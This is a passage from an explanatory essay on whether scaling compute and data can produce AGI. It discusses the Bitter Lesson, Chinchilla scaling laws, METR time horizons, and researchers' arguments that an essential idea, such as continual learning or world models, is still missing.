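### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout 70 years of AI research. Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computing. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can do little to improve a program except build in what people know about the task, which helps right away and is satisfying. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available. Programs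 full of hand-written knowledge are often too complicated to benefit from it, so simpler methods that can use it overtake them.

Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition between speech recognition programs. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recorded speech how likely one sound is to follow another. These statistical programs did much more calculation than the others, and they won.

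These examples show a pattern, but Sutton chose them with hindsight and doesn't count the general methods that failed despite using a great deal of computing power. Researchers also still build some human knowledge into their systems. Sutton mentions that image recognition networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

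The essay is about which ideas to look for, so it gives little support to the view that ideas no longer matter. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is added, and he wants researchers to build systems that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that AI does need "fancy algorithms", but that they must scale with computation.

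He thinks language models fit his lesson only in part. They use enormous amounts of computation, but training them on text that people wrote also puts in human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he predicted that systems learning from their own experience would eventually overtake language models. Patel asked why such a system couldn't start from a language model. Sutton replied that it could in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

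The history of Go gives each of them some support. AlphaGo succeeded after starting from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger after learning only from games against itself. Developers of language models now follow pretraining with extensive trial-and-error learning, the approach Patel suggested, and it has worked well so far.

### The scaling hypothesis

The strongest claims for scale came after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2 and much the same design. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), had expected the benefits of size to be running out by about 100 billion weights. But GPT-3, with 175 billion, improved as much as earlier trends predicted. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

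Gwern distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The strong version implies that known methods are enough. It holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data. The weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms for each part of a mind, though each part will work better with more computing power.

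The argument for the strong version is that a model needs knowledge of the world and reasoning to predict text well. Early in training, a network learns that *e* is more common than *z*, then learns spelling, which words go together, and grammar. The remaining errors are harder to remove. A model needs some knowledge of the world to predict whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, and it needs to follow the reasoning in an argument to predict how the argument ends. Gwern concludes that perfect prediction would require true understanding.

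Even Gwern found this argument a little like a magic trick. Several known methods would produce intelligence in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. Perfect prediction may require more text than exists, or a different kind of network. The argument makes it plausible that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, but it can't show that training one is practical. GPT-3 mattered to Gwern because it suggested that it might be.

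Dario Amodei had reached a similar view by 2017, when he was at OpenAI and wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he described it to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The memo held that clever techniques don't matter very much, and that progress depends on about seven things:

- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
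- the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
- the length of training
- a training goal that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or earning a reward
- two factors to do with keeping the numbers in the network stable as it trains

Amodei says he still holds this view and has seen little that conflicts with it. His list is broader than the memo's name suggests, since two of its seven items are about data. The item about training goals also leaves a lot of room for new ideas. Someone who invents a better goal has arguably found a better method, but Amodei can count the result as support for his hypothesis.

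In 2019 Dario Amodei thought there was about an even chance that scaling would work. By 2026 he gave 90% odds that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He has seen unpublished results, but he also runs Anthropic, whose value depends on the forecast.

Albanie's account of what he calls the Compute Theory of Everything is more a story of how people change their minds than a formal argument. He thinks engineers come to believe in scale only when it shocks them in a field they know too well to be easily impressed. It happened to him in image recognition, and in 2025 he watched sceptical colleagues begin to use AI in their daily work. He didn't expect progress to plateau, because far larger data centres were due to open over the next few years. Such stories are good evidence that experts underestimated scale in their own fields, but weaker evidence about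 fields where it hasn't yet worked, because experts there have had no such experience to change their minds.

### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws are the quantitative part of the case. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

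loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

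Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, so multiplying both numbers by ten takes 100 times as much compute.

| Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
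| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. GPT-6 Astra's training used about 16 times the compute in the middle row and a sixth of the compute in the bottom row.

Developers can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Earlier models were too large for the amount of text they learned from. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. Chinchilla was trained on 20 and outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many weights and took about as much compute to train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model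 afterwards. Developers often use a much higher ratio, training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The constants depend on the training text and how researchers fit the formula. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to results from a different collection of web text. With those constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the predicted loss from 2.02 to 1.94, a somewhat smaller drop. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large models from the results of small ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large models grew, so the bottom row of the table is only a rough guide. Still, the formula is much more definite than most AI forecasts, and it gives developers a reason to pay for a large training run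 before they see the result.

### Why a small drop in loss can matter

A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. (The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability.) This small gain compounds over a passage. For 1,000 tokens of real text, the better model gives the whole sequence a probability about 10⁵³ times higher.

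The improvement probably isn't spread evenly across tokens. Most tokens will be easy for both models or equally hard for both. If the whole gain came from one token in 50, the better model would give the right token in those places a probability about 460 times higher than the weaker model would. Those might be the places where the text depends on a calculation or on something a character said ten pages earlier.

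Gwern gives the example of a sentence about someone called Janelle, which should continue with "she" and not "he". Always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing would lower a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the mistake. More serious failures, such as describing a dead character as alive, are rarer and affect the average even less.

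For the same reason, the loss doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. Gwern describes how a network might learn arithmetic. At first, memorising sums is the easiest way to predict them. With more examples, the memorised table would have to become enormous, and a general procedure for addition becomes simpler. The network may then switch fairly suddenly from memorising to using the procedure, while its average loss over all text barely changes. When asked in 2020 what a larger model would learn, Gwern answered "I don't know", and nobody else knew either.

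Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly because of how people measure them. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore turn a useless system into a useful one, but a developer who knows only the loss can't predict when that will happen.

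Prediction is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people and models guess the next token of ordinary web text, and found that even fairly small versions of GPT-3, which were plainly far from AGI, did better than the people. The models probably gained so much from knowing common phrases and styles that they could win while being much worse at reasoning. This counts against Gwern's suggestion that a model able to predict text as well as people do would have to understand everything they understand. Matching the human loss isn't enough, and nobody knows how much lower a model's loss would have to be.

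### What the approach had achieved by late 2026

Because loss is such a poor measure of abilities, METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people take on software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to five hours of human work, not to how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The human times come from skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average.

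The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the best model's horizon at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They also estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going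 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent gains have all been in the harder range, above 30 minutes.

Progress has surprised even some careful forecasters. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although METR had made the tasks harder by then.

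Models have improved at mathematics at least as quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved about a quarter of the original problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Earlier models could solve hardly any. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of harder, research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

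These gains came from new methods as well as scale. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can grade each answer made an especially large difference. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad. The first model OpenAI trained to reason in this way, o1, solved 74%, a jump that no scaling law for pretraining predicted.

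Supporters of scale can fairly reply that they expected something like this. Reward was one of the training goals in Amodei's memo. In 2020, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would lead to much larger models that learned from text, video and robotics and served as the basis for reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. Gwern's answer, added in 2025, was "Roughly, yes". This record supports the view that known kinds of methods can be extended a long way, but it gives weaker support to the view that a developer could have kept the methods of 2020 and just added chips.

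### Will the text run out?

Scaling up by Chinchilla's formula requires more text as well as more compute. If all of GPT-6 Astra's training compute had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per weight, it would have had about 2.8 trillion weights and used about 56 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet held roughly 300 trillion tokens of human-written text. At the same ratio, that would be enough for a training run with about 29 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's. If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach that scale in about two and a half years.

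Developers can also use the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes through the data are almost as good as new text, and that further repetition eventually adds nothing. Because the ideal network size grows in proportion to the data, four times as much text supports 16 times as much compute. That would allow a run about 460 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, or nearly five years of growth. Text may run short sooner, because much public text is poor and developers often use more than 20 tokens per weight. But a shortage of text seems unlikely to stop scaling immediately.

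Synthetic data, which comes from models or simulations, could extend the supply. Sutton calls it "a big mistake" in the interview with Sequoia Capital. He argues that the world is vastly more complicated than any simulation, and that simulations leave out most of what an AI would need to learn. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, he says, experts would have to work out how it should fly before anyone could generate the right data.

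The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that some companies had trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation and then adapted them to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to correct those simulations whenever they didn't match reality. He would prefer the AI to learn its own simulation and correct it from experience.

Their objection is strongest for physical and social tasks. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers, so a model can generate thousands of attempts and developers can train on the correct ones. People still write many of the problems and the checking software, but they don't have to write the solutions. A model can also collect new data by running code, using websites or controlling a robot. This is close to the learning from experience that Sutton wants, although he doubts that language models are a good starting point. The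 data limit is therefore a serious problem for scaling on text alone, but a smaller one for Amodei's broader hypothesis.

### Diminishing returns

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns. In the worked example, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next lowers it by only 0.06. Supporters usually answer that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable. That may be true, but it is hard to test because nobody knows which abilities a given reduction will bring.

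In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues more broadly that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with 8 billion weights, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion weights and was less than a year older. She also stresses that scaling laws have been much better at predicting loss than performance on real tasks.

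The comparison exaggerates the difference in compute. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model used about a fifth as much compute, not a twentieth. But Hooker's point still holds. Chinchilla's formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon (1.88) than for Llama (1.95), so Llama's better performance must come from something the formula leaves out, such as better data or training methods. This shows that scale isn't the only way to improve a model, but not that scale has stopped working. Developers can apply the same improvements to large models, and Meta's larger Llama 3 models were better than its small one.

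In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined two newer ways to use more compute: training a model with more reinforcement learning, and letting a trained model reason for longer before it answers. He estimated from OpenAI's published charts that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as 100 times as much reasoning. He combined this with estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth about a thousandfold increase in reasoning, and calculated that matching it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

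Ord thought early progress from reinforcement learning had been cheap because developers started out spending so little on it. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by 9% if it starts at 1% of the budget, but makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive if it starts at half. He noted that xAI had reached roughly half with Grok 4 in July 2025, and concluded that scaling reinforcement learning was close to its practical limit.

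When Patel told Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, Amodei replied that Anthropic sees performance rise steadily with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks. His description is encouraging about how far the trend extends, but it is consistent with Ord's argument, because on a logarithmic trend each further gain still takes ten times as much training time as the last.

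More than a year after Ord wrote, progress hasn't slowed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with no sign of strong diminishing returns. This counts against Ord's practical conclusion more than his arithmetic, because METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with research, so better methods may be offsetting poor returns from any one method. Ord's charts also covered only one mathematics exam and an early version of the technique.

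### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell success from failure. A program can run code or check a proof, but it can't easily judge whether a research direction is promising, and it may take years to find out. For present methods to produce AGI through scale, what models learn from checkable tasks has to carry over to tasks that are hard to check.

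Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise as training tasks become more varied, because broader data had a similar effect on earlier language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and didn't do well on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude statistical regression that it had never seen in that exact form. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers move from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies were building practice environments for individual office programs if models would soon learn to use them on the job. Amodei answered that the aim is to have enough variety for general skills to appear, not to cover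 every program.

He says that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer, but he admits some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

METR's latest tests included work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

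Companies' internal records show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons expected from their models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences that large are hard to dismiss, although the comparison is rough because the expected horizons are extrapolations and not METR's own measurements.

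More scale could still close the gap. Models were poor at programming and mathematics a few years ago, and a weakness they have in late 2026 may be gone by the end of 2027. But developers overcame those earlier weaknesses partly by finding a training signal that suited those skills, and nobody has yet shown an equally good one for judgement.

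## Why do others think an essential idea is missing?

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling, and he now thinks it is ending. He and two colleagues built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and he was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3. In 2024 he left to found Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

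Sutskever thinks companies liked scaling because it was a safe way to spend money. A developer who put more compute and text into a larger network could count on a better model, whereas a research project might find nothing. But text is finite, and although he is sure that 100 times more scale would make a difference, he doubts it would transform everything.

Sutskever's main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn on one task carries over poorly to others. A model might do very well on hard programming tests, yet introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. He compared models to a student who excels at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours and memorising every technique. He and Patel both expected a student who did very well after only 100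 hours to have a better career. Sutskever also suspected that developers make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the public tests they want their models to do well on.

One candidate for the missing piece was a better value function, a running judgement of how well a task is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but in simple reinforcement learning a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. People's value functions seem very robust, perhaps because they draw on emotions. Sutskever described a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Yet Sutskever thought a value function would only speed up learning, and that models could learn the same things without one. He said he had opinions about the deeper principle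 but couldn't discuss them freely, so nobody outside SSI can test them.

Sutskever didn't think finding the principle would require the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckoned were about as powerful as two chips from 2025. Patel objected that people learned how important the transformer was only by testing it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, but said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else that its ideas were right. His one reservation about hardware was that neurons may do more computing than people think.

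Some readers took the interview to mean that progress was about to stall. Sutskever later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. The following year fits this clarification fairly well, since models became much more capable but still did poorly on research judgement in METR's tests. That year fits his remark about 100 times more scale less well, because models had improved enormously by late 2026 while training compute was growing only about 3.6-fold a year. Sutskever could reply that new training methods produced much of the gain, and that he would call those research.

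### What the missing piece might be

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion in initial funding. In his view, language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that they don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

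LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that learns to predict what will happen next in its surroundings and what its own actions would change. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict a compressed description of a hidden part of an image or video instead of every pixel in it. The network can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and still learn that the tree will stay where it is.

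At the same event, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said that no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve predictable sequences.

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study supporting this approach. They found that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026). This is evidence for LeCun's view that the kind of training can matter more than size, but it doesn't show that the same method could produce a model able to do the work of a mathematician or a lawyer.

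Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" supporters of scale like to cite, thinks the missing idea is learning from experience. Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee would. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He took the same position in a more recent interview with Sequoia Capital.

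Sutskever also considers learning on the job central. He pointed out that if an AGI must already be able to do every job, a person isn't one, because people lack most of the necessary knowledge and acquire it as they go. He imagines a superintelligence as something like an eager, brilliant 15-year-old who could learn to be a doctor or a programmer. An AI that never stopped learning by present methods would need roughly three times as much compute to run, because learning from a token takes about 6N FLOP, while just processing it takes about 2N.

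Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects less of a break with current methods. In early 2026 he listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the things models still lacked, and he has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 (*'It's Soon'*) that he expects it within two to three years.

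Hassabis has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether the model could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The training data would include much of what the theory required: special relativity, Einstein's idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and the geometry of curved spaces. The model would have to connect these ideas. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models can make creative leaps of this kind. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his suggestion that an AI should build up physical intuition in a simulated world before it derives formulas.

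Success on the 1911 test would be strong evidence that a model can invent ideas as well as recombine them, provided that its training text contained no later physics. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today. A model that failed might lack creativity, or it might have been trained on too little text.

Altman, whose remark about current hardware opened this discussion, also expects a new design. He said in 2026 that he would bet "there is another new architecture to find", with as big a gain as the transformer brought over LSTMs, the networks that many language programs used before it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, quotes this in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The headline says breakthroughs are needed, but Altman was betting only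 that a much better design exists. He could believe that and still think present designs would reach AGI more slowly.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The 475 respondents were self-selected and about two thirds were academics, so they may not represent the field. They may also disagree about what is missing, since someone who thinks models need a better memory and someone who thinks neural networks are a mistake could both have answered "very unlikely". Some may have changed their minds since March 2025, when AAAI published the result and METR put the best public model's time horizon at about an hour.

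### How much more text does a model need than a child?

Children in English-speaking families hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. At the top of that range a child has heard about 90 million words by the age of 13, so researchers often use 100 million as a round figure. That is about 133 million tokens. LeCun puts the training text of a typical large language model at about 20 trillion tokens. The ratio is:

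20 × 10¹² ÷ (1.33 × 10⁸) ≈ 150,000

For a child who hears only 2 million words a year, the ratio is nearly 600,000. Both figures are much larger than Cotra's estimate that GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of text, partly because GPT-3's training set was far smaller and partly because she assumed that a person takes in about three tokens every second for 32 years.

For children, this ratio counts only language, and LeCun argues that this leaves out most of what they learn from. IT之家 reports his estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. At three bytes a token, 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text come to 60 to 90 terabytes, so LeCun treats both amounts as about 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

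LeCun calculates that a child has taken in as much data by the age of four as a large model. This challenges the view that models learn inefficiently, since children may not be especially efficient learners, but simply have better data. In that case, models would need data from video and robots, but their learning method might be fine. Sutskever thinks the method itself is worse than children's.

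Counting bytes probably overstates what children get from vision. Much of what a child sees is the same few rooms, which barely change from one second to the next. Sutskever made a similar point when he recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time in his parents' house. People who are blind from birth also grow up to be fully intelligent without any of those 100 terabytes, so vision can't be essential. They still learn from touch, sound and their own actions, however, so some kind of contact with the world might be.

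The other common explanation for how little data children need is evolution, which may already have done the equivalent of pretraining. Sutskever accepts this for seeing, hearing and moving. He thinks it fails for mathematics and programming, because people learn them quickly and reliably although their ancestors never needed either. He infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period". The argument is good but not conclusive, since mathematics may rely on much older abilities, such as judging distances and keeping track of objects.

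The genome is also far too small to hold the contents of 20 trillion tokens. If evolution explains why children need so little text, most of what it gave them must be a good way of learning, which is what people who think an idea is missing are looking for.

A more direct reply is that large models already learn quickly from their prompts, though not during pretraining. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model translated between Kalamang and English about as well as a person who had studied the same material. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and the prompt to a person's education, so the ratio of 150,000 is based on the wrong comparison.

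The comparison has limits. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit in such tests came from the grammar book's translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar, which a human student would also use. A person who studies Kalamang for a month can also build on that a year later, while a model loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it and supplies it again. Learning from prompts is evidence that models don't always need vast numbers of examples, but it doesn't meet Sutton's demand for a system that keeps learning.

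### Buying data efficiency with compute

Researchers have also tried to close the gap by training models on as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, gives entrants 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. On some of the challenge's tests, the first winner outscored models trained on trillions of words. But those tests mostly measure grammar and simple language understanding, and a model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones with little information about the world.

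Much of the improvement in BabyLM came from extra computation. After the 2024 round, the organisers reported a strong relationship between entrants' compute and their scores. For the 2025 round, they limited training to ten passes through the text so that entrants couldn't win by repeating it indefinitely. They also added a track in which a small model could learn by interacting with a larger one, somewhat as a child learns from a parent.

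In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a model could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of training text. A network that goes through so little text many times eventually starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse. The team reduced this with weight decay, which discourages memorising by continually shrinking the weights towards zero during training. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions.

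Extrapolated to unlimited compute, the combined recipe would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. But it requires far more computation. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight suggests a network of 10 million weights for the amount of text in the study, and the largest network had 1.4 billion. Each pass through the text therefore took 140 times as much arithmetic, and the recipe needs many passes and several networks. Developers could reduce the computation needed to run the system, because a single network an eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

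NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that the research group Q Labs started in 2026, went further in trading compute for data. Contributors had 100 million tokens and unlimited compute. Within weeks they matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. Their system averaged networks with 18 billion weights in total, 3,600 times as many as Chinchilla's ratio suggests for that much text. A standard run on a billion tokens would use 50 million weights and take 6 × 5 × 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A single pass of the contest's system takes 6 × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 36 times as much, and the networks made many passes.

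A tenfold saving is impressive for a few weeks' work but tiny next to a 150,000-fold gap. These methods also save text by using more compute, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build AGI on cheap hardware. A child needs little text and, on Carlsmith's central estimate, far less computation than went into GPT-6 Astra.

### A tiny model that solves puzzles

*Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. The small model solved 45% of the puzzles in a version of ARC-AGI, a test on which large models had long done poorly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

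The model works by revising its answer. It starts with a guess and a set of numbers that serve as a scratchpad. A network with only two layers updates the scratchpad several times, then uses it to improve the guess, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. During training, the computer compares the guess with the correct grid after each round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve on its current guess. Reusing the same small network gives it the depth of a much larger one.

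The small model scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model of the time, scored 37% on the first set and about 5% on the second. When the organisation that runs the test checked the small model on puzzles its author had never seen, it scored slightly lower, about 40% and 6%. Training took up to three days on four H100 chips. Even at full rated speed, the chips could have done only about 2 × 10²¹ operations in that time, less than a 400,000th of the number used to train GPT-6 Astra.

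The result shows that a good design can replace a great deal of scale on one kind of problem. But the model is not general. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on the example grids from the test puzzles, though not on the test answers, and on about 1,000 copies of each puzzle with different colours, rotations and reflections. It also learns a separate code for every puzzle, so it doesn't work on a new one without further training. It produces only grids and has learned no words or facts.

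Large general models have since overtaken it. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, about ten times the small model's score. The best models had scored only a few percent when that test came out in March 2025. This improvement supports the case for combining scale with long reasoning, and the claim that large models can pick up a rule from a few examples. In March 2026 the organisers released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions, and the leading general models scored below 1% at its launch. ARC-AGI-2 had looked nearly as hard when it was new, so a low launch score is weak evidence that a new idea is necessary.

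### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

The Tiny Recursive Model needs little compute because it is narrow, but Byrnes thinks a general learner could also need little. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes thinks it starts with random connections and uses largely the same learning method throughout. People used that method to invent farming, computers and rockets, although they did not evolve to build rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and these have led only to toy simulations. A program based on a correct and complete theory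 could do everything the cortex does. No existing simulation can, so Byrnes concludes that nobody has such a theory.

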